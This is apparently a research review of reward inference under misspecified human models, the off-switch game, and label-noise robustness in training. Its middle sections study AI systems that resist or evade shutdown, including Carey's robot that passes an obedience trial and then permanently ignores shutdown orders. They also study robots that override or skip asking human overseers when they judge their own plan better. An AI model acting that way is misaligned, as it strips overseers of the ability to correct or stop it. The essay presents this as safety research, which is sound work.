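Real people don't follow the noisy-choice formula for any value of β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether a nearly correct model of a person still leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed choice probabilities, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

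Their first theorem covers actions that can vary continuously. For any dataset and any assumed model of the human, there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as you like and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward exceeds half its largest possible value.

The proof uses a hypothetical person with a very specific quirk. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and their goal makes numbers near 0 best. But they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1, and only when they have this goal. They pick 1, so the learner concludes that they like large numbers. The interval is so narrow that the person's choice probabilities hardly differ from the model's. Hong and colleagues say that a real person is unlikely to have a quirk at precisely the actions that end up in the data.

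Their second theorem is more encouraging. It says that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real choices} \,\|\, \text{assumed choices})\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and learned reward parameters. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The condition is that the logarithm of each choice probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least $c$, under both the real and the assumed model. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Even simple tasks can break this rule. In a three-by-three grid described in the paper, going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

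The constant $c$ also depends on reliability. For a single comparison where $\theta$ is the reward gap, the curvature is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, which is at most $\beta^2/4$. The factor $2/c$ is therefore at least 8 when $\beta$ is 1 and at least 200 when $\beta$ is 0.2. Because the condition also applies to the assumed model, a developer who underestimates $\beta$ as a precaution gets a weaker guarantee.

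Hong and colleagues then bound the modelling error itself for two common biases, a false belief about how actions work and too little concern for the future. If the person discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma^*$ per step and the learner assumes $\hat\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\hat\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$. The bound is linear in the error but very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.90, it allows a divergence of 1,200 nats. A learner that expected random moves from a perfectly predictable person would be off by only 1.6.

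The paper's experiments look more encouraging than its bounds. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a distant goal from the choices of simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control. In a game called Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. Small errors in the learner's model of the human led to small errors in the reward in both settings. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell as they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation. However, the learner had to find just one unknown number in every task, which left few ways to be badly wrong.

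Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward function changes its parameters a lot without changing any decision. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative, yet the two lead to opposite actions. By that measure, a wrong β counts as an error even when it is harmless.

They measure instead whether two rewards rank policies alike, and with unrestricted reward functions they find that arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor can be disastrous. Suppose a reward includes a bonus $\Phi$ for entering each state, which the person gives back on leaving it:

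$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For someone with discount factor $\gamma_1$, these bonuses cancel over time and don't affect behaviour. For someone with factor $\gamma_2$, an amount $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ remains at every step. If the factors are 0.99 and 0.98, this is only 1% of $\Phi(s')$, but nothing limits the size of $\Phi$, so the remainder can be larger than the real reward. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only one reward fits the data best. A developer who restricts the possible rewards to a few plausible features may also rule it out, but risks excluding the true reward.

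## Theory of when a machine should defer to a fallible human

A system that infers goals from choices can give a doubtful choice little weight. But it must either obey or override an order or a veto, and misjudging the human does harm only if it makes the system choose wrongly between the two. How much harm it does depends on the quality of the machine's own plan. Erring towards underestimating people, which has some merit in reward inference, can therefore be a bad policy for obedience, because a machine that underrates its overseers stops consulting them, and then nobody checks its plan.

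### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, which is worth $U$.
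- It can propose the plan and wait. The human then allows it, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let $a(U)$ be the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[a(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

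A rational human allows every plan worth zero or more and stops all others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, $D$ is never negative, because the human always makes the right decision. $D$ is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, though it then has little to gain from waiting.

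The robot gains from waiting for the human's decision only if it is uncertain of $U$ and that decision depends on $U$. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human might err. If something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, triggered the off switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

For a human who makes mistakes, the paper uses the noisy-choice formula, under which the human allows the plan with probability

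$$a(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}.$$

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive to wait becomes

$$D = \sigma^2\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(U)\,(1-a(U))\big] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where a correction means that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The first measures how closely the human's permission follows the plan's real value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. For example, let $\mu$ and β both be 1. A robot with $\sigma = 1$ does better by acting, by 0.13, while one with $\sigma = 2$ does better by waiting, by 0.21. The human is equally reliable in both cases.

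The paper's example at the other extreme is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### A plan with an 80% chance of being good

A simpler version of the game shows what each kind of misjudgement costs. Suppose a machine gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine waits for a human who judges plans correctly with probability $p$, good plans go ahead with probability $p$ and bad ones with probability $1-p$, so waiting is worth

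$$8p - 4(1-p) = 12p - 4.$$

The machine should therefore defer only if $p$ is greater than 2/3.

Now suppose the human is right 90% of the time but the machine estimates 60%. The machine acts and gets 4 when waiting would have been worth 6.8, so it loses 2.8 by underestimating the human. If instead the human is right 55% of the time and the machine estimates 80%, it waits and gets 2.6 when acting would have been worth 4, so it loses 1.4 by overestimating the human.

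A point of accuracy is worth the same on either side of the break-even. Underestimation can do more damage here because there is more room above 2/3 than between 2/3 and a coin flip. In general, let $G$ be the chance that the plan is good times the gain if it is, and let $L$ be the chance that it is bad times the loss if it is (8 and 4 in the example). If $G$ is larger than $L$, the machine should defer when

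$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The loss from underrating a perfect human is then $L$, and the loss from overrating one who guesses is $(G-L)/2$. In this worst-case comparison, underrating is the worse error as long as $G$ is less than three times $L$. With the toddler and the car, $G$ is far above that limit. Overrating the human is the worse error when the machine has very good reason to trust its plan.

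### Deference as insurance

These calculations all assume that the machine's 80% estimate is correct, but the machine may be as wrong about its plan as it is about the human. The next table keeps the same gains and losses and varies the true chance that the plan is good.

| True chance that the plan is good | Act | Wait for a human who is right 55% of the time | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
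|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 80% (the machine's estimate) | 4 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 50% | −5 | −1.75 | 3.5 |
| 20% | −14 | −6.1 | 0.2 |

If the odds are really even, acting loses 5, while waiting even for the 55% human loses only 1.75. Deferring to that human is 1.4 worse than acting if the machine's estimate is right, but 3.25 better if the odds are even. Underrating the 90% human also does much more harm when the odds are even, because acting is then 8.5 worse than waiting instead of 2.8 worse.

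Deferring has extra value as insurance only against overconfidence that the machine's probabilities leave out. Accurate probabilities already account for the machine's mistakes. If they included a 30% chance that the odds were even, the machine would rate the plan 71% likely to be good instead of 80%, and the break-even human reliability would fall to almost exactly 0.55. If the machine is underconfident and the plan is really 95% likely to be good, waiting for a human who is right 55% of the time lowers the expected payoff by 3.7.

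Most of the protection from such a weak human also has little to do with judgement, since a coin flip would stop half of all plans and so halve every loss, to −2.5 at even odds. The human improves on the coin by only 0.75, and the machine could have avoided the loss entirely by switching itself off. A poor overseer is therefore useful mainly when the machine wouldn't consider stopping by itself. Stopping also has to be safe. The game gives stopping a value of zero, which is reasonable for an assistant about to book a hotel but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

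### Which mistakes the human makes

A single accuracy figure hides something important about vetoes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the noisy-choice formula, and show that for any belief and any pattern of errors the robot needs only five numbers. These are the probability $P_+$ that the plan is good, its average value $e_+$ if good and $e_-$ if bad, and the human's accuracy $r_+$ on good plans and $r_-$ on bad ones. With $P_- = 1-P_+$, the value of waiting is

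$$P_+\,r_+\,e_+ + P_-\,(1-r_-)\,e_-.$$

(The theorem as printed has $r_-$ where its proof correctly has $1-r_-$.) It follows that waiting beats acting when the harm the human stops is greater than the benefit the human stops:

$$P_-\,r_-\,|e_-| > P_+\,(1-r_+)\,e_+.$$

Here are three possible overseers for the plan in the example.

| Overseer | Good plans allowed | Bad plans stopped | Accuracy at 80% odds | Value of waiting at 80% odds | Value of waiting at even odds |
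|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 4 | −5 |
| Equally good at both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Strict | 60% | 100% | 68% | 4.8 | 3 |

The overseer who approves everything has the highest accuracy but is useless, because waiting for their decision leads to the same result as acting without it. The strict overseer protects best against harmful actions, despite having the lowest accuracy. A machine that estimated reliability by counting correct decisions would wrongly rank the first overseer above the second.

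Wängberg and colleagues describe a human who errs as someone who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this description counterintuitive and also object that the robot never learns the human's preferences. In their own model, the human makes noisy comparisons, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's tastes before deciding whether to defer. They too find that the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those tastes. Their objection to the "anti-rational" human seems to be only about interpretation, since the five-number formula requires just the probability of each kind of error.

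It also matters whether mistakes fall on important cases. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that Alice would want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice never errs. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the stakes, the expected value of asking is $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so Rob should book without asking if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

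That threshold is so low partly because Alice is assumed to be as likely to reject a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she followed the noisy-choice formula instead, most of her mistakes would involve hotels she hardly cared about. Rob should then keep asking her until β fell to about 0.15, where her error rate would be about 8%. So a machine that estimates Alice's error rate correctly but treats all her errors as equally serious will override her far too soon.

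Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself. Deferring means giving up that decision, and when $\varepsilon$ is 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls this "cold comfort", because whether Alice's answer affects what Rob does depends on its prior beliefs about what she wants. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly in advance, but specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some machines might avoid the information. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases, for example, may do so because evidence could be misleading.

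### What blind obedience costs

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from a series of orders and picks the action that is best on average under its updated beliefs. If the second robot's model of the human is right, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and the two do equally well only if the human never errs. The obedient robot carries out mistaken orders too, so it can't do better than the person giving them.

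In their simulations, with ten possible actions at each step, the robot's advantage over blind obedience grows as it learns, and its obedience falls until it follows only the correct orders. When the human is less reliable, the robot's eventual advantage is larger but takes longer to develop, because the orders are also poorer evidence of what the human wants. Early on, the robot therefore has less basis for overruling an unreliable human than a reliable one.

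How the robot learns also affects its early obedience. A maximum-likelihood robot, which takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, follows the first order whenever any robot of this general type would. A Bayesian robot may refuse a sensible first order because of its prior. Milli and colleagues count this in favour of maximum likelihood, even though the Bayesian robot is optimal when its model is correct.

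*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models an assistant whose job sometimes requires disobedience, as when a guide dog refuses to step into a road because it detects danger that its handler can't see. In the game, a human proposes actions, and an assistant that can recognise harmful ones either carries them out or refuses. The assistant's best strategy is to obey every harmless order and refuse every harmful one, which it can do without knowing the human's goal. The game can still end in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations with no route to the goal, where the assistant keeps refusing harmful orders forever and the human never arrives. The strategy also relies on the assistant recognising every harm, and Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real one could let a harmful order through.

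In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot less sure of its plans made it more willing to defer to a human. But the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less valuable to its users, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### Orders the machine can't make sense of

Milli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience, mainly because the robot's model of what people care about is almost certainly wrong.

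Suppose a delivery robot compares routes only by speed, and its owner orders it to take the middle of three routes because the fastest is noisy and the slowest is steep. The middle route would not be best for an owner who simply liked or disliked speed, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. It has underestimated its owner because its model leaves out noise and steepness. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did better than one that always obeyed. A robot is therefore safer with too many possible explanations for an order than with too few.

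The paper also proposes a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in the simulation. It then checks how often its maximum-likelihood estimate from the first order alone would have led it to follow that order. With a good model, this should be nearly always. If the rate is lower, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results for robots with missing features and barely worsened them for the others.

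*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers relax approval requirements when an AI agent has demonstrated reliability, and that the people deploying it match human checks to the risk and reversibility of each action. This makes sense as long as the agent's record tests the right thing. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) describes a robot that could pass an initial period of obedience and still be dangerous. It can't tell a good action from a bad one that looks similar, so it records both as the same action, and its predictions appear perfect when the human repeatedly chooses the good one. Once the robot is free to act, it picks the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

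### When the machine has the wrong goal

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns a goal that it shares with a human. Carey's main objection is that the theorems about deference assume the machine has represented the possible human goals correctly. Deference can fail if the machine has a wrong model of the human, a wrong reward formula, or a wrong prior.

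In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, in which case the robot calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot believes, correctly, that humans rarely give wrong orders. But its formula rates the risky option best whatever the human prefers, so it can only interpret an order to take the safe option as a rare mistake. It takes the risky option and loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can hope to gain in the other cases.

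Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot treats the command as more evidence about preferences, because none of the preferences it considers possible would make shutting down the best choice. Raising its estimate of the human's reliability from 99% to 99.9% wouldn't help either. A hard-coded rule that the robot shuts down on command does help. The human can then order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This is a stronger form of the insurance argument, because the protection no longer depends on the machine's estimate of anyone's reliability.

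Even a hard-coded rule can fail if the robot finds a way to avoid the shutdown button. Carey tries two repairs. The first gives a large reward for shutting down, which leads the robot to shut itself down even when nothing is wrong. The second gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing, which should make it indifferent between the two. This works if avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward by 0.01. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, together with some incentive for the system to keep the module.

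Freedman and Gleave (2022) give a partial reply in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. Corrigibility is a machine's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. Freedman and Gleave point out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that people may not want strict corrigibility, since an assistant that asked permission before touching each cushion would be unbearable. They prefer one that asks when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. With that condition they concede a good deal to Carey, whose faulty robot has badly calibrated beliefs. Their essay is more useful for the assumptions it relaxes than for this reply.

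### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave extend the original one-round game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the −1 action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to pause and propose the other action. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", meaning "not that, but stay on", because the robot can then infer from a shutdown order that no other action is worth trying either. In most of the failures they examine, the robot pauses or asks again rather than carrying out the rejected plan, so they suggest that corrigibility may fail gracefully.

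Longer tasks also make the human less reliable, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. A robot can get better answers by asking about one small step at a time, but each question takes up the human's attention. In the 80% example, asking a human who is right 90% of the time adds 2.8, so the machine should act alone if the interruption takes away more than that. Competition can also make waiting riskier. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI agents still defer when several of them interact. If each of two rivals expects that the other might act first, both may stop asking, even though either would have deferred on its own.

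In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model the burden of asking in a repeated game. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or check. They prove that, under an assumption about this burden, if the machine gains by acting more independently, the human is no worse off. The result requires the players' incentives to be linked through a shared function, which Overman and Bayati present as a specification for designers to meet, not a fact about existing systems. In one of their simulations, the human overseer knows nothing about the task and, when asked, picks at random among moves that don't lead straight into lava. The machine learned to ask only near the lava, and it reached its goal without any safety violations. This overseer resembles the strict one in the earlier table, who also judges most things poorly but the most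 important thing well.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In all the versions of the game so far that turn on the human's accuracy, mistakes come from faulty judgement. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a perfectly rational human can be unreliable for lack of information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has code for doing it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

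| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. This is because, as the table shows, the human's answers are always right for modern code and always wrong for legacy code. Rating the human at their overall accuracy of 50% would overestimate them on legacy code and underestimate them on modern code.

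Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Better information never lowers the value the pair can achieve together, but achieving that value sometimes requires the assistant to act alone more often. The choice is clear when one side knows everything the other knows, because that side can safely make every decision.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. The operator can't see the break and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Picking the item has a payoff of +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects an average of +49 and would approve. The robot can only proceed or ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. Because the robot expects her to approve, it proceeds without asking, and the load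 falls.

The operator is acting rationally and the robot has predicted her behaviour correctly, but they lack a shared understanding that the robot asks only when something is wrong. With that understanding, she would treat the question as a warning and stop the robot, and the pair would gain 96 on average compared with never asking. Her reliability therefore depends partly on when the robot asks. If it asked about every pick, it could learn little from her approvals about how well she would respond to a real warning.

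## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

With real annotators, nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong, so researchers take labels they trust and change a share of them at random. They can then run a learning method with either the true share of wrong labels or a false one, and measure the difference in accuracy. Setting the share too high underestimates the annotators' reliability, and setting it too low overestimates it.

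Two of the clearest tests, from 2019 and 2021, are in image classification. Both used methods that discard suspect labels instead of correcting for them, which changes how much harm each kind of error does.

### Discarding suspect images

Lyu and Tsang (2019), in *Curriculum Loss*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Neural networks tend to learn clean, easy patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so at first a wrongly labelled image usually has a high loss. Their method therefore ranks each batch of 128 images by loss and drops those with the highest. In its simplest form, it drops 20% of the batch if the assumed share of wrong labels is 20%.

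The corrupted labels contain two kinds of error. In a symmetric flip, the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. In a pair flip, the wrong label is always one particular digit that resembles the right one. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| True share of wrong labels | Assumed share: half the truth | Three quarters | The truth | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
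|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, symmetric | 96.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 35%, pair | 80.6 | 87.9 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 86.7 |
| 50%, symmetric | 78.7 | 87.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 67.6 |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, even a large misjudgement of that share lowered accuracy by at most about three points. When half were wrong, assuming 37.5% lowered accuracy by 11 points, while assuming 62.5% lowered it by less than one. For larger errors, overestimating the share did more harm than underestimating it, as assuming 75% lowered accuracy by 31 points and assuming 25% lowered it by 20. The 31-point drop left accuracy at 67.6%, barely better than the 65.8% that an ordinary network reached by training on every label.

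Suppose half the labels are wrong and the method ranks them perfectly, so it always drops wrong labels first. If it drops 25% of all labels, a third of the remaining ones are still wrong. If it drops 62.5%, it removes every wrong label and a quarter of the correct ones. If it drops 75%, it removes every wrong label and half of the correct ones.

That would still leave about 15,000 correctly labelled digits, which ought to be plenty for MNIST if they were a random sample. But the method keeps the digits that already have the lowest loss. An oddly written 4 has a high loss, so the method drops it, the network never learns it, and its loss stays high. Lyu and Tsang don't explain the collapse, but 67.6% is roughly what a network would score if it always misclassified three of the ten digits. They suggest that future work consider the diversity of each class.

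In *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Their method drops the examples whose labels are furthest from the network's predictions and trains two networks that choose examples for each other. They moved the assumed share of corrupted labels up or down by a fixed number of percentage points.

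| Dataset and true share of wrong labels | Accuracy with the assumed share 10 points too low | At the truth | 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 65.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 69.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 70% symmetric | 53.9 | 60.3 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 37.7 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% symmetric | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

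Overestimating the annotators lowered accuracy in every case, while underestimating them raised it in five cases out of six. The method therefore usually did better with an underestimate than with the true value. Liu and colleagues call performance stable when the assumed share is too high, which is fair except for the third row, where accuracy fell by more than five points.

A false assumption can work better than a true one because the ranking is imperfect. Suppose 50 of 100 labels are wrong and the method drops 50, of which 42 are wrong and eight are correct. Eight of the remaining 50 labels, or 16%, are then wrong. If the method drops ten more, and half of those are wrong, only three of the remaining 40, or 7.5%, are wrong.

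Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how far wrong labels can push the average training update off course. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the method keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples, they prove that the error in the update is at most

$$Ck\,\frac{3\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon} + Cv\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $k$ is the strongest pull that any correct label has on the network's output, $v$ is the strongest pull from any label that the method keeps, and $C$ is a constant. The method drops the examples with the strongest pulls first. If it drops at least as many examples as there are wrong labels, $v$ can't be larger than $k$. If it drops fewer, a label with an enormous pull may remain, and they argue that even one such label could ruin the update.

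This explanation is convincing for regression, where a label can be wrong by any amount, but less so for the classification results in the table. In classification, the pull is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, and its length cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$. No single wrong label can dominate, so the losses more likely occurred because more wrong labels remained.

### How many correct labels a method can afford to lose

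The two experiments are easier to compare if we count the correct labels that the method throws away. Let $t$ be the true share of wrong labels and $a$ a higher assumed share. If the method drops a share $a$ of the examples, then even with a perfect ranking it loses this fraction of the correct labels:

$$\frac{a-t}{1-t}.$$

The table lists the largest overestimate of the error rate for each dataset and type of mistake, along with the smaller overestimate for two of the MNIST cases. It omits two CIFAR-100 cases that resemble their CIFAR-10 counterparts.

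| Experiment | True share wrong | Assumed share | Correct labels lost, at least | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | 20% | 30% | 13% | −0.3 |
| MNIST, pair | 35% | 44% | 13% | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, pair | 45% | 55% | 18% | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50% | 60% | 20% | +2.7 |
| MNIST, symmetric | 50% | 62.5% | 25% | −0.6 |
| MNIST, pair | 35% | 52.5% | 27% | −11.2 |
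| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 70% | 80% | 33% | −5.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 70% | 80% | 33% | +0.9 |
| MNIST, symmetric | 50% | 75% | 50% | −30.9 |

Losing up to about a quarter of the correct labels did little harm and often helped. Losing more usually hurt, though not on CIFAR-100. Nine cases from two methods are too few to establish a threshold, and the MNIST figures are approximate because the version Lyu and Tsang tested also adjusts how many images it drops to the network's current mistakes. But the pattern makes sense, because an overestimate of ten points matters little when 80% of the labels are correct and is serious when only 30% are.

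In theory, underestimating annotators' reliability is the dangerous error with loss correction, because the unbiased loss can then keep falling without limit as the model grows more confident. Discarding labels avoids this problem because a dropped label has no effect on training. A moderate underestimate then loses some data but also removes some mistakes that the method would otherwise have missed. A developer can't tell which way to err without knowing how the training method uses the estimate.

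An estimate of the share of wrong labels may also be unnecessary. Lyu and Tsang tested a version of their method that chooses examples by their losses alone. In five of six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20%, 40% or 60% of labels wrong, it scored two to three points higher than the version that uses an assumed share.

### Flipped preferences between film reviews

For language models, the usual experiment flips preferences instead of class labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, their unbiased loss, on a task with a known right answer. They gave a GPT-2 model the opening words of a film review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier scored the reviews, with positive ones close to 1, and the higher-scoring review in each pair counted as the better one. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, with 40%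 of the preferences flipped.

They also tried the same three losses in RLHF, by using them to train a reward model. These are the mean scores of the finished models' reviews:

| Training | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative loss, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust loss, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so with a mean of 0.88, about one review in eight came out negative.

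The order in the DPO column is what the theory predicts. Every pair has a definite winner, so the correct preference is 100% and the recorded one is 60%. With unlimited data, ordinary DPO would give the better review a probability of 0.60. Conservative DPO with the true flip rate would give it 0.52, and robust DPO would give it 1. In these experiments the constant $\lambda$, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, was 0.1. Training to a preference probability of $p$ then multiplies the model's odds of writing the better review by

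$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{10}.$$

That comes to about 58 for ordinary DPO and 2.2 for conservative DPO, while robust DPO has no limit. The measured scores for ordinary and conservative DPO were much closer together than those factors suggest, perhaps because training lasted only 1,000 steps and covered the data about 1.6 times.

Ordinary DPO's final lead of 0.05 over the conservative loss may not mean much. Ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so its score changed between checkpoints by several times that lead. In RLHF, the conservative loss did better than the ordinary one. The advantage of the robust loss is more believable, because it scored 0.99 at every checkpoint and also came first in RLHF.

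Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test the robust loss with a wrong flip rate on this task. The formula suggests that overestimating the annotators would have done little harm. If the loss assumed a flip rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4, its target would be 0.75, which multiplies the odds by about 59,000. Even an assumed rate of 0.2 would multiply them by about 1,000. Assuming a rate above 0.4 would put the target above 1, but on this task a model can hardly be too sure that a positive review is better. The experiment therefore can't show the main danger of the robust loss, which is that it may turn a real difference of opinion into a certainty.

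The experiment that comes closest to testing a wrong flip rate used Anthropic's dialogue data, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers whose true flip rate was unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With that setting, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. This doesn't establish that 0.1 is the true flip rate, because the held-out comparisons also contain the annotators' mistakes.

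### When allowing for mistakes costs more than the mistakes

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared these losses on larger models. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on two sets of dialogue preferences and one of summary preferences, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with reference answers. For robust and conservative DPO, they searched for the best $\varepsilon$ for each dataset and flip rate, so these methods had a better estimate of $\varepsilon$ than most developers could get.

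Averaged over the two models and three datasets, the win rates were as follows (in percent). ROPO is their own method.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.3 | 59.3 | 55.3 |
| Robust DPO | 63.4 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 59.9 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 74.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 |

Without added flips, ordinary DPO beat robust DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. With 20% of labels flipped, each method won three, and with 40% flipped, robust DPO won all six. Many of the individual gaps are a point or two, which is within the sampling error of a test with 500 or 805 prompts, and one of the ordinary DPO scores came from another team's published model. Still, the crossover is hard to attribute to chance. Robust DPO scored about two points lower than ordinary DPO with no added flips and almost four points higher with 40% flipped.

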